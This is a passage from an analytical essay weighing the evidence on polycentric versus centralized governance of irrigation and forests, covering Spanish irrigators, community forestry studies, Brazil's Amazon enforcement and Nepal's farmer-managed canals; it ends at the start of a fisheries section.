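Studies that cover ten years or more have become more common. Baldwin and colleagues describe one by Biddle and Baehler (2019), who followed two water systems over several decades and found that the attitudes and behaviour of political elites could reshape institutions for better or worse. Kellner and colleagues (2019) examined how people changed the rules for licensing a hydroelectric dam to encourage negotiation between those who wanted renewable power and those who wanted to protect the environment. Longer histories cover the Great Barrier Reef and two lobster fisheries, the latter in Barnett and Anderies's *Weak feedbacks, governance mismatches, and the robustness of social-ecological systems* (2014). Much of this work traces how institutions changed, so it is better evidence on adaptive capacity than on how fast a harvest or a water table recovers.

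The time span a study covers can change its conclusion. Thiel summarizes a study of Kenya by McCord and colleagues (2016), which found that water reforms led people to experiment with new approaches and that local water supplies improved at the same time. The researchers still feared that governance might become too complex in the medium to long term, which a few years of improvement cannot rule out.

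### Spanish irrigators in a drought and a price shock

Villamayor-Tomas comes closer than most to testing resilience because he followed the same farmers through two different shocks. The farmers belong to Riegos del Alto Aragón, a 135,000-hectare irrigation project in north-eastern Spain. Fifty water user associations each run one irrigation system, and an umbrella organization coordinates them. A public river basin authority manages the two reservoirs that supply the project.

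The first shock was the drought of 2005–06. The basin authority divided the available water among user groups in proportion to their rights. The umbrella organization gave farmers quotas that they could move from one system to another, so many concentrated their water where it would produce the most. The associations tightened monitoring, reused drainage water and pumped from wells. In the 38 systems with data, available water fell by 60 per cent, but "irrigation performance", the ratio of water received to water the crops needed, fell by only 20 per cent.

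The second shock came in 2008, when the government abolished the cheap electricity tariff for irrigation. In a group of associations that used sprinklers, electricity consumption rose by about 50 per cent between 2005 and 2009 and the bill by more than 150 per cent, so the average price per unit rose by at least two-thirds. The associations moved irrigation to hours when electricity was cheaper and bargained jointly with suppliers. The umbrella organization also ran seven turbines on the canals, which from 2011 produced nearly as much electricity as the project used. But regulations prevented the associations from pooling their own power, and their costs still followed market prices.

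Villamayor-Tomas attributes the difference to governance. The associations are public authorities for water, with votes in the basin authority and power over their own canals. They have no such status for electricity, where the rules changed often and a few firms dominated generation. This explanation is plausible, and the detail about who held which powers makes it more convincing than a correlation would be. But it doesn't show that polycentric governance made the farmers more resilient than a central authority would have.

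Neither sector in this comparison represents centralized water governance well. Villamayor-Tomas writes that Spain's water sector resembles a centralized system built around basin authorities, although local associations have strong autonomy within it. The electricity sector was a market with more than 200 retailers and, by 2002, five generating companies. A central agency with the same reservoirs might have managed the drought equally well. The shocks also differed, because the drought ended when rain returned but the subsidized tariff never came back. Farmers in this dry region also had far more experience with drought than with losing a tariff.

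The measure can also understate the damage from a drought, because it compares the water a farm receives with the needs of only the crops it planted. Suppose a farm usually receives 100 units of water and its crops need 100. In a drought it receives 40 and plants only half its land, so its crops need 50. Its irrigation performance falls by only 20 per cent, to 40/50, or 80 per cent, though it may have lost half its harvest. The figures for available water are based on flows into the reservoirs, so they leave out water stored from earlier years, which could have eased the shortage. The drought data cover only 2004 to 2007, which leaves a single year as the baseline.

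The two shocks were linked because a measure meant partly to protect farmers from drought left them more exposed to electricity prices. The government had paid farmers to replace flood irrigation with sprinklers and drip systems, many of which need electricity. These systems covered less than 20 per cent of the project in the early 2000s and more than half by 2015. A study that ended in 2007 would have shown the new equipment as a gain in resilience, but not the greater exposure to electricity prices.

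### What a fair test needs

A fair test would compare similar places, such as ten polycentric river valleys and ten run by a central agency, all with similar rainfall, crops, reservoirs and incomes. Someone who did not know how the valleys had fared would classify them using the four questions above. The exact number of valleys is arbitrary, but one pair would not be enough, because one valley might have had a better engineer or a milder storm.

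The valleys would also need to face the same shock, such as a drought that hit all of them about equally hard. Otherwise a regime might look resilient only because its drought was milder. A study could repeat the comparison with a price shock or a flood, since a regime that withstood one kind of shock might not withstand another.

Researchers would then need data from several years before the drought until well after most valleys had recovered. Suppose the polycentric valleys behaved like regime B in the ten-year example and the central ones like regime A. Yields just after the shock would be 80 and 60, a difference of 20. But the polycentric valleys started 10 units lower, so that figure understates how much better they held up. The right comparison is between the changes:

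(80 − 90) − (60 − 100) = −10 + 40 = 30

This calculation assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the drought. Data from earlier years help to check that assumption. In Palau, a 2015 stock assessment found that 11 commonly caught species were close to or below the level at which they could replenish themselves, but without data from earlier years it could not show whether the stocks had held up better under community management than afterwards.

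Finally, the researchers would have to choose their measure in advance, because accurate figures from the ten-year example could support different conclusions. A supporter of regime A could report total output, a supporter of regime B could report the years to recovery, and someone who wanted a tie could report the units regained per year. The researchers should also decide beforehand how much of a system has to fail before they count the whole system as having failed. If nine districts in a valley get through a drought easily and the tenth runs dry, the valley's average harvest may hardly change, so a study should report the worst-hit district as well as the average.

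## What forest studies show

Satellites have recorded the world's forests for decades, so researchers can compare ways of governing forests without relying on experts' scores. Most studies compare community or decentralized management with state control or with no programme. They measure how much forest remains, but rarely how well it withstood or recovered from a shock. They are good evidence on whether local users look after a forest as well as a ministry does, which is a narrower question than whether several connected centres of authority are more resilient than one.

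### A count of 643 community forests

In community forest management, the people who use a forest have some say in running it. Indigenous peoples and local communities formally own or manage about 14 per cent of the world's forests. Hajjar, Oldekop and colleagues (2021) collected 643 cases in 51 countries from 267 published studies for *A global analysis of the social and environmental outcomes of community forests*. For each case, they recorded whether the forest, local incomes and people's rights to use the forest had improved after a community forestry programme began.

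| Outcome | Cases with data | Improved | No change | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental condition | 524 | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Income | 316 | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| Access rights | 249 | 34% | 12% | 54% |

Only 122 cases had data on all three outcomes, and 18 per cent of those, or 22 forests, improved on all three.

Forests often improved while people lost access to them. In 83 of the 186 cases with data on both forest condition and rights, one improved while the other declined, and in 82 per cent of those the forest improved. Some programmes replaced village custom with stricter official rules, so a forest can count as community-managed even though its users have less freedom than before.

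The result closest to the polycentric claim is that cases labelled "co-management" were more likely than others to report gains in both forest condition and income. Two large programmes, India's Joint Forest Management and eastern Africa's Participatory Forest Management, also divide authority between users and government but did not show this advantage. Hajjar and colleagues suggest that "co-management" implied a more equal division of power. However, they took the label from the original studies, where researchers may have applied it more readily to partnerships that were working well.

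Communities that already made their own management rules by custom also tended to do better. Some of the success credited to programmes may therefore have come from institutions that existed before them.

Only 8 per cent of the cases came from studies designed to isolate a programme's effect. Simpler comparisons can mislead. For example, a community forest might grow by 2 per cent over ten years because young people are moving to the city and abandoned fields are turning back into woodland, while a state forest in the next valley grows by 3 per cent for the same reason. A before-and-after study of the community forest would show an improvement, even though that forest did slightly worse than its neighbour. Such a study would also count a programme as a failure if its forest shrank by 5 per cent, even if the forest would have shrunk by 15 per cent without the programme.

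### Comparing like with like in Nepal and India

Matching reduces this problem by comparing places that have a programme with similar places that don't. *Reductions in deforestation and poverty from decentralized forest management in Nepal* (Oldekop, Sims and colleagues, 2019) used matching to study more than 18,000 community forests. It compared subdistricts that had community forests with subdistricts that didn't but had started out in similar social, economic and physical conditions. Between 2000 and 2012, community management reduced deforestation by 37 per cent and poverty by 4.3 per cent, relative to what would otherwise have happened.

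The absolute effect on forests was small. *Community forest management simultaneously reduces poverty and deforestation in Nepal*, a University of Manchester briefing on the study, puts the avoided loss at 1.7 hectares for each small administrative area. If that is 37 per cent of the expected loss, such an area would otherwise have lost about 4.6 hectares in twelve years. The programme worked better where community forests were larger and older, and less well where people were poorer.

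Matching can only adjust for measured differences. If villages with energetic leaders set up community forests sooner, some of the 37 per cent may be due to the leaders. The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Another matching study of the same programme, *The effects of the Nepal community forestry program on biodiversity conservation*, found higher biodiversity but perhaps lower carbon stocks.

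Somanathan, Prabhakar and Mehta (2009) compared forests in the Indian Himalayas that village councils manage under a 1931 law with neighbouring forests that the state manages. According to *Effects of Decentralized Forest Management (DFM) on Deforestation and Poverty* (Samii, Lisiecki and colleagues, 2014), the study used satellite images of land on either side of the boundary. Adjacent strips usually have similar rainfall, soil and distance from a village, so a difference in tree cover probably comes from who manages them. The council forests did at least as well as the state forests, at about one-thirteenth of the cost. A 2005 version of the study, *Does decentralization work?*, also compared council forests with unmanaged village commons and found that councils had increased tree cover in broadleaved forest but not in pine.

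Comparing forests on either side of a boundary can overstate the effect of council management if villagers move their cutting across the boundary. Suppose a council stops villagers from cutting ten trees in its forest, and they cut ten in the state's forest instead. The council's forest then has ten more trees than it would have had, and the state's has ten fewer. The study finds a gap of twenty trees, although the council has saved none overall. Samii and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed had dealt adequately with this kind of spillover.

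The cost saving may be more robust than the conservation result, because even equal conservation at a thirteenth of the price would favour the councils. But a low budget can leave out costs to villagers. In Kenya, members of community forest associations had incomes more than $500 a year lower on average, according to a 2022 study by Lambini and Nguyen. The Himalayan councils also depend on the state for enforcement. They can fine rule-breakers, but if someone refuses to pay, the council must use the state's legal system, which is so difficult that councils rarely do it.

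### Why counts and pooled estimates disagree

Samii and colleagues found only eight quantitative studies of decentralized forest management that met their standards, and none was a randomized experiment. Estimated improvements in the annual rate of forest change ranged from 0.026 percentage points, for broadleaved forest in the Himalayas, to 0.80 points, in a Bolivian study. The Bolivian figure covers only areas where cutting was illegal, where stronger municipal governance was associated with annual losses of 0.6 per cent instead of 1.4. Over ten years, a forest of 1,000 hectares would shrink to about 940 hectares at the lower rate and 870 at the higher. For all the Bolivian forest in the study, the estimated improvement was 0.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.95 to 2.75, which includes both serious harm and a large benefit.

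Samii and colleagues thought the outcomes were too different to average. A decade later, there were enough comparable studies to calculate an average. *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025) pooled eight studies of how land tenure reforms, including land titles, recognition of Indigenous territory and permits for community forestry, affected annual deforestation. The average effect was −0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.11.

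The −0.03 is not a percentage. It is a standardized effect, the difference between the groups divided by how much the outcome normally varies:

effect = (mean with reform − mean without reform) / standard deviation

A negative number means less deforestation. If annual deforestation rates had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, −0.03 would mean a reduction of 0.06 points a year, and the interval would run from a reduction of 0.32 points to an increase of 0.22 points.

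The pooled interval is oddly wide, at 0.27. Pooling studies that largely agree, as these did, usually produces a narrower interval than any one of them has, yet each of the three largest studies had an interval less than 0.1 wide. The uncertainty about the average of these eight studies may be smaller than the review reports, though the average would still be close to zero.

The count by Hajjar and colleagues suggests that community forestry usually works, while the pooled estimate could suggest that it has no effect. One reason for the difference is that a count ignores the size of each effect. If eight forests each grow by 1 per cent and two each lose 10 per cent, 80 per cent of the cases are successes, but the average change is a loss of 1.2 per cent. A count also gives every study equal weight, while a pooled estimate gives more weight to precise studies. In the 2025 review, three studies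 carried about 90 per cent of the weight, covering secure land tenure in the Brazilian Amazon, Indigenous lands in the Chaco forests of South America, and community forestry permits in Mexico.

The two methods also used different comparisons. Most of the 643 cases compared a forest with its own past or with another forest that might differ in many ways, while the eight pooled studies tried to estimate what would have happened without the reform. The reforms differed too, since giving a farmer private title is not the same as community management. None of the 15 studies that Doswald and colleagues used in their various averages came from Nepal, which has some of the most favourable evidence.

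An average effect near zero can also include programmes that worked and others that did not. In Ecuador, Holland and colleagues (2017) found that land titles with conservation conditions cut deforestation by about 34 per cent, while titles without them had no significant effect. In Madagascar, community management had no detectable effect on deforestation on average between 2000 and 2010, but contracts that banned commercial use of the forest reduced it. The pooled estimate is a better guide than individual studies to the average effect of tenure reform, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a particular reform and does not support the idea that the number of authorities matters by itself.

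### Madagascar's political crisis

*The effect of a political crisis on performance of community forests* (Neugarten, Rasolofoson and colleagues, 2024) comes much closer to a test of resilience, because it followed two kinds of forest regime in Madagascar through the same shock. In 2009 an opponent of the president took power amid unrest. Foreign governments cut aid and investment, the economy fell into crisis, and illegal loggers moved into the forests. The crisis officially ended in January 2014.

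The researchers compared 362 community forests with 45 protected areas run by Madagascar National Parks, all set up before 2005. The parks were generally higher, steeper and further from roads, so they would have lost less forest even without guards. To correct for this, the researchers divided the forests into squares 90 metres wide and matched community squares with park squares in similar places. They then measured how far each group's deforestation departed from its pre-crisis trend, allowing for changes in rice prices and weather.

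Both regimes did badly during the crisis, and the study found no significant difference between them. After the crisis, from 2014 to 2017, community forests lost between 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points more of their forest each year than similar land in the parks. The extra loss came to about 36,000 hectares in total, though the margin of error was nearly 29,000. Community forests continued to do worse after 2017, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

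This result is evidence against the view that local management is always more resilient, and the study's design is strong because it covers years before, during and after the shock. However, the result is less secure than it first appears, because the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level when the researchers allowed for similarities among sites in the same region. They also could not explain why deforestation jumped after the crisis.

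Here too, which forests look more resilient depends on the measure. In the unmatched data, the community forests lost 0.7 per cent a year before the crisis and 2.0 per cent after it, while the parks went from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent. The gap grew from 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, which makes the parks look more resilient. But losses rose about threefold in the community forests and three-and-a-half-fold in the parks, so the parks did slightly worse in proportional terms. The gap in percentage points is more useful for judging how much forest is left.

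The comparison is harder to interpret as evidence about polycentric governance. A community forest in Madagascar formally has several centres, because a local group signs a contract with the national forest department and sometimes with local government too. But the communities received no central funding, and there are no national data on how the contracts work from day to day. Many communities may have managed their forests alone despite the contracts. Neugarten and colleagues think that a lack of money and staff explains much of the forests' poor performance, which would mean that decentralization failed because it came without resources.

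Evidence from armed conflicts is also mixed. During Nepal's civil war, user groups faced extortion and lost access to some of their forests, but one study found that local institutions still cooperated and reduced forest fragmentation. In Colombia, large protected areas reduced deforestation more effectively during fighting between the government and guerrillas. These studies covered different wars and outcomes, so they cannot show which regime is more resilient to conflict.

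### Indonesian districts and Bolivian municipalities

After President Suharto fell in 1998, Indonesia gave its districts more power and split many of them, increasing the number of local governments. District officials could profit by allowing illegal logging. In *The Political Economy of Deforestation in the Tropics*, Burgess, Hansen and colleagues (2012) used satellite data to track deforestation as districts split. Each additional district in a province raised the province's deforestation by about 8 per cent, and local timber prices fell.

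The researchers explain this with the economics of competing sellers. Suppose the price of a log in a province is 100 minus the number of logs sold, and allowing logging costs officials nothing. A single district earns most by selling 50 logs at a price of 50. If it sold more, the lower price would reduce what it earned on all the others. With two districts, each bears only part of that loss, so each sells more. If there are *n* districts and each maximizes its own revenue given what the others sell, then

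total logs sold = 100*n* / (*n* + 1).

When the number of districts rises from two to four, total sales rise from about 67 logs to 80 and the price falls from 33 to 20. Together, the districts earn less and have less forest left. The farmers who overpumped their aquifer were in a similar position, but here the officials who were supposed to prevent overuse were the ones taking too much.

These districts competed, which the 1961 definition of polycentric governance accepts as a way for centres to take one another into account. They also shared national forestry laws, but no one could make them obey. A supporter of polycentric governance could still call this fragmentation, but Indonesia shows that independent centres and shared rules on paper can make overuse worse when officials profit from it. It doesn't show that a single national authority would have protected the forest, since a single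 corrupt seller would also have cut trees.

The evidence from Bolivia is more favourable. A 1996 forestry law made municipalities responsible for monitoring forests and enforcing environmental rules, and wider reforms increased some of their budgets as much as tenfold. The review by Samii and colleagues includes one Bolivian study, Andersson and Gibson (2007), which compared 30 municipalities in the Santa Cruz region. Those with stronger local governments had less illegal clearing, but because all 30 were decentralized, the study does not show that decentralization itself reduced it.

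*Decentralization can help reduce deforestation when user groups engage with local government* (Wright, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) compares local government territories in Bolivia with matched territories in Peru, where the national government kept more control over forests. Forest cover was more stable in Bolivia, but only where forest user groups actively engaged with local officials. Those municipalities also did more forest work, cooperated more with their neighbours and had better ways to settle disputes.

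Of the forest studies here, this one bears most directly on the claim about connected centres, because it separates having several centres from having links between them. Its main weakness is that it did not assign user groups to engage with their municipality. People may be more willing to attend meetings with a local government that already works well, so engagement could be as much a result of good governance as a cause of it. The study also compares only two countries, and Peru differs from Bolivia in more than its forest law.

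### Brazil's satellites and presidents

Brazil is the best-known case of central control over forests. In 2004 the federal government began a plan to reduce deforestation in the Amazon. A satellite system detected new clearings and sent alerts to the federal environmental agency, whose inspectors could fine the people responsible and seize their equipment. According to Brazil's space research institute, clearing fell from about 27,800 square kilometres in the year ending July 2004 to about 4,600 in the year ending July 2012, a drop of over 80 per cent.

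Enforcement was one of several causes. Soybean and beef prices also changed, soy traders agreed in 2006 not to buy from newly cleared land, and the government restricted credit to landowners who broke environmental rules. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) isolates the effect of enforcement by comparing places with more and less cloud cover. Clouds hide clearings from the satellites, so inspectors are less likely to visit overcast places, for reasons unrelated to how much farmers there want to clear land. The comparison showed that enforcement reduced deforestation and did not simply push it into neighbouring areas.

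Supporters of central authority would predict this result. A single measuring system covered a forest larger than most countries, and one agency could act on the measurements without asking every municipality for consent.

The gains depended on the government's willingness to use these powers. Clearing began to rise again after 2012 and had reached about 7,500 square kilometres a year by 2018. President Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in 2019, weakened the environmental agencies, and clearing reached about 13,000 square kilometres in the year to July 2021. Satellites still detected the clearing, but inspectors did less about it. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva restored enforcement after returning to office in 2023, and clearing had fallen to about 5,800 square kilometres by the year to July 2025.

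One change of government weakened protection across the whole Brazilian Amazon, which supporters of polycentric governance see as the danger of a shared cause of failure. But the same concentration of power also made recovery fast, with annual clearing falling by more than half in four years. Independent local authorities might have kept more of the gains under Bolsonaro, but they might also have competed for logging and ranching money, as Indonesia's districts did, and never achieved the first reduction in clearing.

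### From forest cover to resilience

Forest studies show that users do not generally ruin a forest when the state does not control it. Nepal's communities reduced deforestation, and Himalayan councils did as well as the state for much less money. But the pooled results and what happened in Indonesia show that transferring power to local bodies is not reliably good for forests. Only the Madagascar study used a matched comparison to follow community and state management through the same shock, and it could not identify which community forests had working links to other authorities.

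Filling that gap would require a survey before the next crisis. Researchers could visit a few hundred community forests in one country and record whether each community meets regularly with its municipality and the forest department, whether it gets money or guards from them, and whether it can refuse their instructions. After a coup, a drought or a jump in crop prices, they could use satellite images to compare well-connected community forests, isolated ones and state parks, measuring how much forest loss sped up in each group and how long it took to return to its earlier rate. If the well-connected forests did better than both other groups on similar land, that would support the polycentric claim.

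A government could strengthen the test by randomly choosing which isolated communities receive both regular contact with officials and a budget for patrols. Some would need to receive only the budget, to separate the effect of the contact from that of the money.

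## Farmer-run and government-run irrigation in Nepal

In Nepal, researchers can compare local and state management across hundreds of canals. Farmers run thousands of irrigation systems, some centuries old, according to *An Institutional Analysis of the Effects of Different Modes of Assistance* (1998). The government runs others, many of which it built with foreign aid from the 1960s onwards. Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist Wai Fung Lam and their colleagues built a database of both kinds. Researchers also followed 19 of the farmer-run systems for about thirty years, through a civil war and two severe earthquakes.

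### Why the head of a canal may need the tail

A canal starts at its headworks, the dam or weir that diverts water from a river. Farmers near the headworks (head-enders) can take what they want before any water reaches the farmers at the far end (tail-enders). Traditional headworks are made of boulders, wood and mud, and floods wash them away so often that farmers have to keep rebuilding them. The head-enders usually can't do this alone, which gives the tail-enders something to bargain with.

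Suppose a canal carries 100 units of water in the dry season. The first 50 units are worth $10 each to each half of the farmers, and any further units are worth $2 each. If the head-enders take all the water, they earn $600 and the tail-enders earn nothing. If the two halves share it equally, each earns $500. If nothing stops the head-enders, they will take everything, gaining $100 while the tail-enders lose $500.

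Now suppose that rebuilding the headworks takes 100 days of work, at a cost of $1 a day, and the head-enders can supply only 60 days. Nobody gets any water unless the tail-enders help, so they can demand half of it in return for their labour. The head-enders agree to share, and the farmers together earn $900 after the cost of the work.

An aid agency that replaces the boulders with concrete saves the farmers $100 of work a year, but the head-enders then no longer need anyone's help. If the head-enders keep sharing the water, the farmers earn the full $1,000 between them. If they go back to taking all of it, the farmers' total income falls to $600, which is $300 less than before they were given the free headworks.

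The tail-enders could offer to buy their half, which is worth $500 to them and only $100 to the head-enders. But the head-enders could accept the money and then take the water at night, so the deal needs somebody to enforce it.

In *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital*, a 2002 speech, Ostrom sought to explain why Nepali irrigation systems with permanent headworks performed worse than those without them, while systems with fully lined canals performed well. Lining reduces seepage, so more water reaches farmers at the far end of the canal. Ostrom attributed the poorer performance of systems with permanent headworks to how the headworks were introduced, not to the concrete itself. The government or a donor often built them without finding out who already had rights to the water, then left the farmers to work out how to share it.

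A later analysis of 232 farmer-run systems supports only part of this account. Farmers with permanent headworks trusted one another less, but their canals were not significantly worse maintained. Canal lining was associated with more trust among farmers and better maintenance.

In *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal*, Regmi describes how the government's Chiregad project made the water supply less reliable in an area that five farmer-run systems had irrigated. The government built permanent headworks and cement-lined canals, and appointed a new users' committee that included none of the old systems' water managers. All five villages had received enough water before the project, but only three received it consistently afterwards.

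### Building the database

In 1989 the American aid agency USAID sent Ostrom and two colleagues to evaluate Nepal's decentralization programme. Ostrom found it to be one of the most centralized of its kind in the world. She saw little use in just criticizing it, so the team decided to compare farmer-run and government-run irrigation instead.

The researchers collected 135 case studies, many by the irrigation specialists Prachanda Pradhan and Robert Yoder, and began to code them by answering the same questions about each system. The case studies often lacked information the team needed. With money from the Ford Foundation, the researchers visited 80 systems, where they filled gaps, checked their earlier coding and added new cases. Shivakoti and Ostrom (1993) compared 127 systems. By 2000 the database had grown to 231 systems, 183 run by farmers and 48 by the government.

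The clearest difference was in how well water reached the tail, the far end of the canal. Ostrom reports, citing *Institutional opportunities and constraints in the performance of farmer-managed irrigation systems* (Joshi, Ostrom and colleagues, 2000), that 53 per cent of farmer-run systems delivered adequate and predictable water there, compared with 11 per cent of government-run ones. If the researchers had data on every system, that would be about 97 farmer-run systems and 5 government-run ones. Farmer-run systems also tended to be in better repair, lose less water on the way to the tail, and have a higher cropping intensity (the number of crops grown on the same land in a year).

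Lam's *Governing Irrigation Systems in Nepal* (1998) is the fullest analysis of the earlier data. It combined many variables into measures of physical condition, water delivery and agricultural productivity. According to Regmi's summary, farmer-run systems did significantly better on all three. Farmers also followed the rules closely in more than half of the farmer-run systems, compared with a fifth of the government-run ones.

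Differences in terrain or size could produce such gaps even if management made no difference. Researchers therefore used regression, which in its simplest form fits an equation such as

performance = *a* + *b* × (farmer-run) + *c* × (size) + *d* × (slope),

where "farmer-run" is 1 for a farmer-run system and 0 for a government-run one. The number *b* then estimates the difference between a farmer-run and a government-run system of the same size and slope. According to Ostrom, farmer-run systems still performed better after the researchers had controlled for size, slope and other relevant physical characteristics.

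### Were the canals comparable?

Farmer-run and government-run systems overlap only partly in size. *Analyzing Performance and Agricultural Impacts of the Mahakali Irrigation System, Phase-I*, by Negi, Oli and colleagues, reports that the government's Mahakali system was designed to irrigate over 3,400 hectares. The 19 hill systems that researchers followed irrigated a total of 625 hectares, or about 33 each on average. Researchers can't learn much from a regression about how farmers would run a canal a hundred times larger if the data contain few farmer-run canals of that size.

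John Ambler of the Ford Foundation raised this problem early on. In response, the team added larger farmer-run systems and smaller government-run ones so that they could compare more medium-sized systems of both kinds. Ostrom says the new cases strengthened the earlier results. Norman Uphoff, writing in the same volume as Ostrom, also points to Chhatis Mauja, a large system that farmers had managed effectively for decades. This evidence is convincing for medium-sized systems but much less so for the largest ones, where it rests on a few examples.

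Controls for terrain may also miss differences between rivers. In the Chitwan district, Regmi compared irrigation systems on steep, seasonal rivers that flow south from the hills with systems on gentler rivers that flow all year. Systems on the gentler rivers had better infrastructure and higher agricultural productivity, but farmers on the steep rivers followed their rules more closely. A researcher who looked only at harvests could credit management for results that came from the river. This could bias the national comparison in either direction, depending on which rivers the government chose for its canals.

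Failed farmer-run systems may have disappeared before anyone could study them, while a government canal can remain in official records however badly it works. Ostrom acknowledges that some farmer-run systems failed completely. For missing cases to explain the whole gap at the tail, the database would have to have missed roughly 700 failures, because 97 successes at a true success rate of 11 per cent would imply about 880 farmer-run systems in all.

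The database could have missed that many failures, though it is a large number. *From Design Principles to Principles of Design* (Ratajczyk 2018) cites an estimate of 100,000 farmer-built systems in Nepal, so the database includes fewer than one in 500. The team started with systems that somebody had already written about, and researchers may prefer to write about canals that work. The gap is too large to dismiss, but 53 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the success rate of Nepali farmers in general.

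Even a perfect comparison of single canals would mainly test community management. In *Beyond markets and states*, Ostrom uses the Nepali studies more narrowly, to challenge the presumption that governments always manage resources better than users do.

The rivers are a better place to look for polycentric governance, since each of the 19 systems shares its water source with at least two others. Ratajczyk found that farmers had built one canal to catch water leaking from another, but that one association's new plastic pipe had cut off people who wanted the leaking water. The database records each canal as a separate case, so it has little information on how the users of neighbouring canals deal with one another.

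### Nineteen canals after an aid project

In 1985 a Nepali government body, the Water and Energy Commission Secretariat, began an aid project in the hills around the Indrawati River. According to Shivakoti's *Alternative Interventions to Assist Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal*, its staff chose 19 of the area's 119 irrigation systems, looking for reliable water, room to expand, and users who would accept new members.

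The project aimed to strengthen the farmers' organizations as well as their canals. Farmers ranked the repairs they wanted, did much of the construction and could spend any savings on further work. Project staff redesigned 41 per cent of the 150 highest-priority structures at the farmers' request. The area the canals could irrigate grew by more than half. Farmers also visited well-run systems elsewhere, where they attended annual meetings and studied records of who had contributed labour.

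These visits gave the farmers a chance to copy rules that worked, as groundwater users around Los Angeles had done. But a survey after the next monsoon found that farmers in only one system were following all of their new rules. Those in eight others were using their rules, and those in the remaining ten had nothing to report.

Researchers recorded the condition of the systems before the project, in 1991 and again in 1999. Ratajczyk used these records to trace how each system changed.

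| Measure | Improved, then declined | Improved without a later decline | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical condition | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Technical effectiveness | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Economic efficiency | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Area of the system | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Water supply at the tail | 0 | 7 | 12 |

The first three rows show that most of the early gains faded. Some decline was likely, since the structures were new in 1991 and eight years old in 1999. The categories also don't show whether a system ended up better or worse than before the project. The farmers' ability to share water declined less widely than the condition of the canals. Water at the tail became less adequate or predictable in only four systems and stayed the same in eight.

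In *Analyzing the Dynamic Complexity of Development Interventions* (2010), Lam and Ostrom asked what the irrigation systems with lasting gains had in common. Like Knieper and Pahl-Wostl in their study of river basins, they looked for combinations of conditions rather than estimating each one's effect separately. Better infrastructure alone wasn't enough to sustain gains, which tended to last where farmers kept maintaining the canal together and had some combination of agreed rules, fines for breaking them and steady local leadership.

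This fits the bargaining account, because rules and fines can protect farmers at the tail of the canal once concrete has reduced the need for their labour. But 19 systems are too few to test many combinations of conditions. The cause may also run the other way, since farmers have more reason to attend meetings and obey rules when the canal brings them water. Without similar records for the valley's other hundred systems, researchers can't tell how much of the early gain came from the project or whether canals that received no help also declined.

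### War, migration and the earthquakes of 2015

Ratajczyk returned to the valley in late 2016 and reached 17 of the 19 systems. Landslides and washed-out roads had cut off the other two. All but one of the 19 were still operating, and people blamed that one's failure on the conflict between Maoist rebels and the government.

Floods damaged the canals nearly every year, and the farmers usually repaired them with their own labour. The earthquakes of April and May 2015 did far more damage than they could handle. The earthquakes destroyed more than 95 per cent of the houses in the worst-hit parts of the district and damaged all 19 irrigation systems. Eighteen months later, the systems were working at 60 per cent or less of their earlier productivity, and farmers were still struggling to get machinery and materials for repairs.

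Farmers on neighbouring canals could do little to help one another because the earthquakes had hit all of their systems. Ratajczyk points out that help for one system also left less for the rest. Any additional canals in the same valley would have been exposed to the same earthquakes. The farmers needed connections to people outside the damaged area. The visits between farmers in the 1980s might have grown into a network of this kind, but nobody kept them going after the project ended.

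Ratajczyk concludes that local management is generally more resilient than government management, but that farmers need outside support for shocks as large as the earthquakes studied. The study supports the second conclusion much better than the first, because it did not follow any government-run canals through the earthquakes.

Slower changes are harder to judge. When people leave to work elsewhere, fewer are available to clear and repair the canal, and some systems have responded by collecting cash instead of labour. Tail-enders may keep their bargaining power if head-enders need their money as much as they once needed their labour. CDKN (2017), a climate and development network, describes Nepal's farms as very vulnerable because of the monsoon climate and the terrain. The Indrawati records can't show how well the systems are adapting to climate change. Only 29 of the database's more than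 500 variables have complete data for all 19 systems in all three rounds, and researchers did not track farmers' problems consistently.

Outside help also depends on coordination between public bodies, which may be poor. *Community Irrigation Project*, a page of lessons from an Asian Development Bank project, says that Nepal's central government will need to give technical support to provincial and local bodies under the country's new federal system. In that project, the national electricity authority was slow to connect pumped irrigation systems, so they did not start working until the project was ending.

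### Handing government canals to their users

Many governments have handed irrigation canals over to their users, partly to save money. Senanayake, Mukherji and Giordano (2015) reviewed the evidence from such transfers in *Re-visiting What We Know about Irrigation Management Transfer* and found mixed results. If farmer management alone explained the gap at the tail, these transfers should have improved the canals, so management is unlikely to be the only reason that canals built by farmers succeed.

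*Institutions, Incentives, and Irrigation in Nepal* attributes the poor performance of government-run systems to a failure to give users a sense of ownership. Transferring a system to a users' association can formally put the association in charge without creating that sense. Regmi reports that officials often saw the new associations as a way to obtain farmers' cooperation and did little to help them govern. Many of the officials were engineers who preferred construction to management. The farmers doubted that the transfer would work and were unwilling to give it their time.

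Farmers who build a canal together have to decide early on who owes labour and who gets water. Farmers who take over a government canal may inherit permanent headworks and neighbours near the head of the canal who are used to taking as much water as they want, with no agreed way to punish them. Uphoff notes that in the Philippines, managers of government systems often struggled to sustain effective management even after borrowing structures and incentives from farmer-run systems.

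Canal size may also matter. DWRI, Nepal's irrigation department, included all or part of four major government systems on the southern plains in one transfer programme. These systems are much larger than a typical hill canal, so results from the hills may not apply to them. Where the government transfers only part of a system, users still depend on the agency that controls the rest. This arrangement could be polycentric if the users' association had real powers, such as the right to withhold fees when the agency failed to deliver water. If the association's only duty is to clean the ditches, the agency can ignore it as easily as farmers at the head of a canal with concrete headworks can ignore those at the tail.

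## Fisheries: co-management, central quotas and catch shares

The case for central authority is stronger at sea than on a small canal. Farmers can see when a canal runs dry, but fishers can't count the fish left in the sea, and many fish cross the boundaries people draw. Someone has to estimate the size of the whole stock (the population of one species in one area) before anyone can say how much is safe to catch.

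### Three ways to limit fishing

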